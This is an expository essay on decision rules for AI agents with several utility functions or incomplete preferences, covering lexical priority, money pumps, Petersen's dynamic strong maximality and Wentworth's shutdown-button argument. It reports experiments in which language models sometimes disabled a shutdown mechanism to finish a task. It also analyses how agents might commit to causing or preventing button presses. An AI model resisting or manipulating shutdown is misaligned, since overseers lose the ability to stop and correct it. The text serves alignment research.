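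Designers could require the system to ask whenever a rule permits more than one option. With two independent functions and $n$ options, the same option ranks first on both with probability $1/n$, so a system with 1,000 options would have to ask 99.9% of the time. It would ask less often if the functions ranked options more similarly, but the reward models in the ensemble experiments also ranked the same candidate first less often as the number of candidates grew. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that handing every hard choice to the driver would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and make it dangerous. Asking is more practical when decisions are infrequent and slow.

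Even a cooperative system sometimes does better by acting without asking. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants to delete files, and her assistant has code that works on only one of two operating-system versions. She knows which version she has and the assistant knows which version its code is for, but neither knows what the other has. Suppose, for illustration, that all four combinations are equally likely, and that running the right code is worth 3, running old code on the new version is worth −2, and running new code on the old version is worth −5. If the assistant always asks, she should agree only when she has the new version, and the average result is 0.25. If it runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average is 1, because she can then infer which code it has from whether it asks.

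### Answers from people whose values are unsettled

Deferral works in the off-switch game because the person knows what she wants. If she does not, her answer may reveal little. She may pick arbitrarily, like the traveller choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* adds that she may form a preference only while deliberating. Deliberation matters more for serious decisions, such as that of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. If the student decided by deliberating, he would change what he valued, so his answer would not be evidence of a preference he already had.

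Misreading an arbitrary answer as a preference can make a harmful extreme look better. If someone with no preference between two ordinary options, a and b, happens to pick a, a system might infer that $u_1$ should get at least half the weight. The extreme option e ranks first when $u_1$ has more than 5/7 of the weight, so this inference would double the share of admissible weights on which e ranks first, from 2/7 to 4/7.

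A follow-up question can help distinguish equally good options from incommensurable ones. Someone who finds Barcelona and another city equally good should prefer Barcelona as soon as it becomes slightly cheaper, but someone who finds them incommensurable may still have no preference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that this is unlikely to work in large surveys, because most people cannot reliably distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty or indifference. It suggests giving the system several reward models with slightly different weights and treating disagreement between them as a sign of a hard choice.

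That would identify hard choices without resolving them. Picking at random is quick and easy, but seems inappropriate for a decision like the student's. A system could instead revise its own objectives through deliberation, as people do. No known technology lets a system do this in the full human sense, and such revision would make it harder to keep the system's goals aligned with people's.

### Requirements that come first

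Benavoli and colleagues propose giving some requirements *lexical priority*. The agent compares options on the most important requirement first and uses the next one only to break ties. For shutdown, obeying the person's command ranks above doing the task. A large bonus for obedience would be less reliable, because it would have to exceed anything the agent could gain by disobeying, and that amount grows with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make all obedient plans infinitely good, so the agent could not choose between them.

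The language models of 2025 did not follow such a strict order. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

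The same idea could exclude harmful extremes. Suppose the first requirement is that an option is worth at least 0 on every admissible function. Options a, b, c and d meet it and e does not, so maximality then permits only a, b and c. Option e stays excluded however much its value on $u_1$ rises. A fixed floor also reverses the effect of adding functions, because each new function can exclude options but cannot readmit them. In the railway example, a floor of 0.3 excludes the crash, whose value is 0 on the human function, even if its value is 1 on another.

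The drawback is that one mistaken function can exclude every good option. If no option meets the floor, all options tie on the first requirement and the second determines which are permissible, so e becomes permissible again. Designers would therefore have to ensure that the agent always has a harmless option that meets the floor, and accept that it may often take only that option. They would also have to set the zero point of each function.

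Risk causes another kind of paralysis. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive out for coffee. If its first requirement is to minimize the probability of a death, two plans will almost never tie, and the robot will choose the safest one even if it is useless. Ignoring risks below one in a million would let it drive, but someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable for getting coffee. Benavoli and colleagues consider shutdown an easier case because the command is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready when an aircraft's autopilot switches off.

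## What happens over a series of choices

A system that manages a company or a power grid makes a series of choices, and each choice affects which options remain. A permissive rule can allow every choice in the series and still let the system end up with an option that the rule would have rejected at the start.

### Permitted steps that add up to a loss

Suppose the agent has c = (5, 4) and can exchange it for b = (0, 10). Neither option dominates the other, so maximality permits the exchange. The agent can then exchange b for d = (4.5, 3), which maximality also permits because d is better on $u_1$. If the agent accepts both exchanges, it ends with d, which is worse than c on every admissible function. E-admissibility and interval dominance also permit both exchanges.

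A series of acceptable trades that leaves an agent worse off is called a money pump. Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes pumps that force an agent into a loss from those that allow one. The series from c to d allows a loss but does not force one, since the agent could have kept c or stopped at b.

The loss is possible because maximality permits both b and d when they are the only options, but rules out d when c is also available. With a single utility function, an agent that never accepts an option worse than its current one cannot end up with a worse option than it started with.

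If the agent compares each new option only with its current one, more options can make the loss much larger. From c, a move to (5.1, −6) raises $u_1$ by 0.1, and a move from there to (−4.9, −5.9) raises $u_2$ by 0.1. Together, the two moves lower each function by 9.9. After ten such pairs, the agent is at (−94, −95).

### Small steps to a harmful extreme

A series can also lead to e = (30, −50), for example through these options:

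$$(5, 4) \to (10, 0) \to (15, -10) \to (20, -20) \to (25, -35) \to (30, -50)$$

Each step gains 5 on $u_1$ and loses between 4 and 15 on $u_2$. No option in the series dominates another, so an agent that ends at e, unlike one that ends at d, has not passed over an option that is better on every function.

A safeguard that blocks any step that lowers $u_2$ by more than 15 units would prevent a direct move from c to e, which lowers it by 54, but it allows this series. As the option set grows, the agent is more likely to find intermediate options that divide a large change into small ones. A limit on the total loss in $u_2$ since the start would avoid this problem.

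Repetition is dangerous even without gradual steps. After maximality had removed d, an agent that sampled from people's usual behaviour had a 0.25% chance of picking e in one choice. If it faces the same choice 1,000 times and cannot undo e, the chance that it picks e at some point is about 92%.

### Remembering options and choosing whole plans

The agent can remedy this by remembering the options it has passed over and refusing any option that one of them dominates. At b, it would remember c and refuse d. This also stops the downward series of paired moves, but not the series that leads to e.

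An agent that knows which choices are coming can instead compare whole plans. In the first example, it can keep c, move to b and stop, or move to b and then d. Maximality rejects the last plan because d is worse than c on every function.

Comparing every plan soon becomes impractical, since ten successive choices with ten options each produce ten billion plans. A common shortcut, called backward induction, applies the rule to the last choices first, then considers earlier choices using only the partial plans that survive. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) shows that this works for maximality and E-admissibility, but not for interval dominance or for choosing the highest worst-case value. With interval dominance, it still keeps every plan that maximality permits.

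A plan is only useful if the agent follows it. If the agent reaches b and then applies maximality to b and d alone, the rule permits d again. Petersen therefore proposes a rule that takes account of earlier comparisons.

### Strong maximality and its dynamic version

Petersen's proposal builds on *strong maximality*, a rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. It rejects an option if some alternative is strictly preferred to it, and also if the agent is indifferent between it and a rejected option. Write $x \approx_A z$ if $x$ and $z$ are the same option or a chain of indifferences within $A$ connects them, and $y \succ z$ if the agent strictly prefers $y$ to $z$. The rule is then

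$$C_{SM}(A) = \{x \in A : \text{no } y, z \in A \text{ have } x \approx_A z \text{ and } y \succ z\}.$$

In Bradley's example, a teacher has a range of marks for each of three students in two subjects. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths, and their ranges overlap in English, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Carol is clearly better than Bob at maths but clearly worse in English, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher does not rank them against each other. If the teacher has to pick one student, maximality permits Ann and Carol. Strong maximality permits only Ann, because Carol ranks equal with Bob, who ranks below Ann.

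Bradley proves that maximality and strong maximality permit the same options whenever preferences are transitive. Preferences based on dominance are transitive, so the two rules agree in the examples with c, b, d and e. Any extra protection in those examples has to come from the dynamic part of Petersen's rule.

*Dynamic strong maximality* permits a plan at a given point if it meets two conditions:

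- The plan is strongly maximal among those still available.
- No other plan that meets the first condition was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

When the agent reaches b, both b and d meet the first condition. But at the start, when c was available, the rule permitted b and rejected d. The second condition therefore excludes d.

*Suzumura-consistent* preferences contain no cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict one. Bradley shows that, for finite option sets, strong maximality always permits something exactly when preferences meet this condition. Petersen proves that an agent with such preferences cannot be forced into a loss when there are no chance events, even if it doesn't look ahead. Petersen also proves that if the agent knows all the choices ahead and follows the dynamic rule, it can reach all the strongly maximal outcomes and no others.

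With chance events, the guarantee is that any plan the agent permits now will stay permitted later, and any plan it permits later is one it would have accepted earlier. Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same and that it values a plan by averaging over what might happen. The first proof also assumes that the probability of an event does not depend on the agent's plans for afterwards, but a version using backward induction does not need this assumption. Both proofs assume a finite number of plans and precise probabilities, so they apply to agents with unsettled values but not to agents with a set of probability functions.

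These guarantees do not exclude harmful extremes. In the series from c to e, all six options are undominated, so the dynamic rule permits the agent to stop at any of them, including e. It would exclude e if the agent could foresee a plan that ends at f = (31, 2). The rule also compares only outcomes, so it can permit a plan that does serious harm along the way unless the description of the outcome includes that harm.

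### The argument that incomplete preferences become complete

*Why Not Subagents?*, an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. The argument, which Wentworth summarises in *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem*, concerns an agent that keeps what it has unless an alternative is better on every function.

Suppose the agent will start with either d or b, each with probability 50%. If it starts with d, it can exchange it for b, and if it starts with b, it can exchange it for c. Neither exchange is an improvement on both functions, so the agent refuses whichever one it is offered, and its expected values are (2.25, 6.5). If it commits in advance to accepting either exchange, it ends with b or c, each with probability 50%, and its expected values rise to (2.5, 7). The commitment is better on both functions, so the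 agent has a reason to make it.

Wentworth considers AI systems that should not interfere with their own shutdown button. In his version, someone presses the button in outcome b, and nobody does in c or d, where c is better than d. The designers want the system to work for c rather than d, but never to spend resources on causing or preventing a press. Complete preferences cannot produce this behaviour, because a system indifferent between b and each of the others would also have to be indifferent between c and d. But with incomplete preferences, the system can gain by committing to cause some button presses and prevent others. The overall chance of a press stays at 50%, but people no longer control when it happens.

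An agent that makes every such commitment ends up using one exchange rate between its functions, because an agent with inconsistent rates could still do better on all of them by changing some of its choices. For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to face either of two choices. In the first, it accepts a loss of 3 on $u_2$ for a gain of 1 on $u_1$. In the second, it refuses a loss of 1 on $u_2$ for a gain of 1.1 on $u_1$. On average, this changes its values by (0.5, −1.5). Reversing both answers would change them by (0.55, −0.5), which is better on both functions.

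The conclusion has a mathematical basis if the agent can randomise among its policies. Maximality and E-admissibility then agree, so for every undominated policy, some weighting of the agent's functions ranks it first. It is less certain whether a real agent would find and make all the necessary commitments. Wentworth says only that it can "potentially" do so.

An agent that has settled on one weighting chooses as if it were maximising a single function. With options a to e, it picks e if its weight on $u_1$ is high enough, and it never picks the compromise c.

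A settled weighting can still be safer than an unsettled one. Suppose the agent draws a weight at random, with all weights equally likely, and cannot undo e. If it draws once and keeps the result, the probability that it ever picks e is 29%, however many times it faces the choice. If it draws a new weight each time, that probability is about 97% over ten choices.

Requiring every commitment to improve on the starting point also gives some protection, but only for the average result. Suppose the agent starts with c and can commit to taking e in 5% of cases and an option worth (4, 8) in the rest. The average result is (5.3, 5.1), which is better than c on both functions, even though e is disastrous for $u_2$.

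An agent can also complete its preferences without fixing one weighting for all future choices. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) points out that the complete ranking can come from a separate procedure, including a cautious one. For example, the agent could rank policies by their worst-case expected value. With a, b, c, d and lotteries over them, the best policy is an even lottery between a and b, worth 5 on each function, which ranks first when both functions have equal weight. Adding e does not change the best policy. Adding f changes it to a lottery between b and f, worth about 7.9 on each function, which ranks first when $u_1$ has about 21% of the weight. The agent's choice still ranks first at some weight, but that weight depends on the available options, and a high score on $u_1$ alone is not enough for the agent to choose e.

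### Petersen's reply and the objections to it

Petersen rejects the claim that agents must complete their preferences to avoid dominated outcomes. In his view, *Why Not Subagents?* assumes an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps a default option unless it prefers something else. An agent that follows the dynamic rule avoids dominated outcomes without complete preferences.

Petersen's larger worry is what he calls *trammelling*, in which repeated choice narrows an agent's permitted options. If it went far enough, an agent that started with incomplete preferences would come to behave as if they were complete. He argues that this does not happen when the agent knows which choices lie ahead. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it walks towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but both options were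 permitted when it set off.

A single series of choices also doesn't show that an agent has complete preferences. Suppose an agent using maximality chooses from c, b and d, and the rule permits c and b. An observer might conclude that the agent is indifferent between those two, and predict that it would always choose a slightly better version of b, worth (1, 11), over c. But maximality permits both c and the improved b, so the prediction could be wrong.

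Wentworth replies in the comments on Petersen's post that the proposal merely "frontloads" the trammelling, because the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. For shutdown, he cares about what the agent does, and it matters little that it was once permitted to do something else. Petersen agrees that having several permitted plans is not enough to make an agent safe to shut down, but he considers it useful because an agent with no preference between two outcomes has no reason to make one of them more likely.

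Another commenter on the post considers an agent that makes two choices in a row. In the running example, it can keep d or exchange it for b, which is incomparable to d, and it can later exchange b for c, an improved version of d. Since c dominates d, an agent that plans ahead always moves to b, even though it has no preference between b and d. If b is an outcome in which someone presses the button, the agent may therefore interfere with the button on its way to c. Petersen answers that neither b nor c is mandatory, because the agent may still end at either. This only partly answers the objection, because the move from d to b is mandatory.

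Wentworth's focus on behaviour seems right for harmful extremes. If an agent has chosen a plan that ends at e, the fact that c was also permitted doesn't help anyone. But Petersen's argument matters for predicting the agent's next series of choices, since an agent that went to e once may choose c the next time.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Thornley, whose shutdown proposal relies on incomplete preferences, accepts that an agent that sticks to a plan can act as if it has completed its preferences. But he argues that trammelling only adds preferences where there were none and does not reverse existing ones. If an agent already prefers not to resist shutdown, repeated choice should not change that. His argument assumes that resisting always uses resources the agent could have put to better use, which might not be true of a system with spare computing power. The same reasoning suggests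 that if designers exclude e with a requirement that takes priority over everything else, repeated choice will not make e permissible again.

### New options between steps

Trammelling is harder to avoid when the agent discovers options it had not foreseen. Suppose it knows only about c and b, chooses b, and then discovers that it can exchange b for d. To avoid ending up with something worse than c, it has to refuse d every time, even though it has no preference between b and d. Petersen extends the dynamic rule to such cases by also counting the options that were available before the discovery.

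| What the agent discovers | Effect of earlier choices | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the choices and chance events it foresaw | No narrowing | Conceptual argument |
| New choices, but no new outcomes | No narrowing | Proof, without chance events |
| New outcomes | Limited narrowing | Proof, without chance events |
| New choices or outcomes, with chance events | Probably similar | Conjecture |

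The limit in the third row depends on *comparability classes*, which are groups of outcomes that the agent can compare with one another but not with anything outside the group. Petersen proves that, however many outcomes the agent discovers, its choice stays open between at least as many outcomes as there are classes. The classes suit Thornley's agents, which compare only lives of the same length.

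They suit an agent with several utility functions much less well. The proof assumes that if the agent can compare one option with a second and the second with a third, it can also compare the first with the third. Here, f dominates both a and e, but neither a nor e dominates the other. Petersen's bound therefore does not cover even this small example, and such cases become more common as the option set grows.

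Narrowing can also be protective. Suppose an agent passes over f, chooses b, and is later offered e. Even if f is no longer available, remembering it is enough for the agent to reject e, because f was better on both functions. But if b then disappears and only a and e remain, the rule permits both, because the agent had rejected both on account of f and neither was more choiceworthy than the other. Property alpha guarantees that e stays excluded when options are added, but not when an irreversible step also removes some.

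For the same reason, the order of discovery, which makes no difference while every permitted plan remains available, matters once the agent has acted. An agent that has already carried out e gains nothing from discovering f afterwards. Suppose there are $k$ plans that dominate e, and all $k + 1$ plans are equally likely to arrive in any order. The chance that e arrives before all the others is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

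This is 50% with one better plan and 10% with nine. A more capable search may find more repairs for an extreme plan, but those repairs can rule out the plan only if the agent waits for them before taking an irreversible step.
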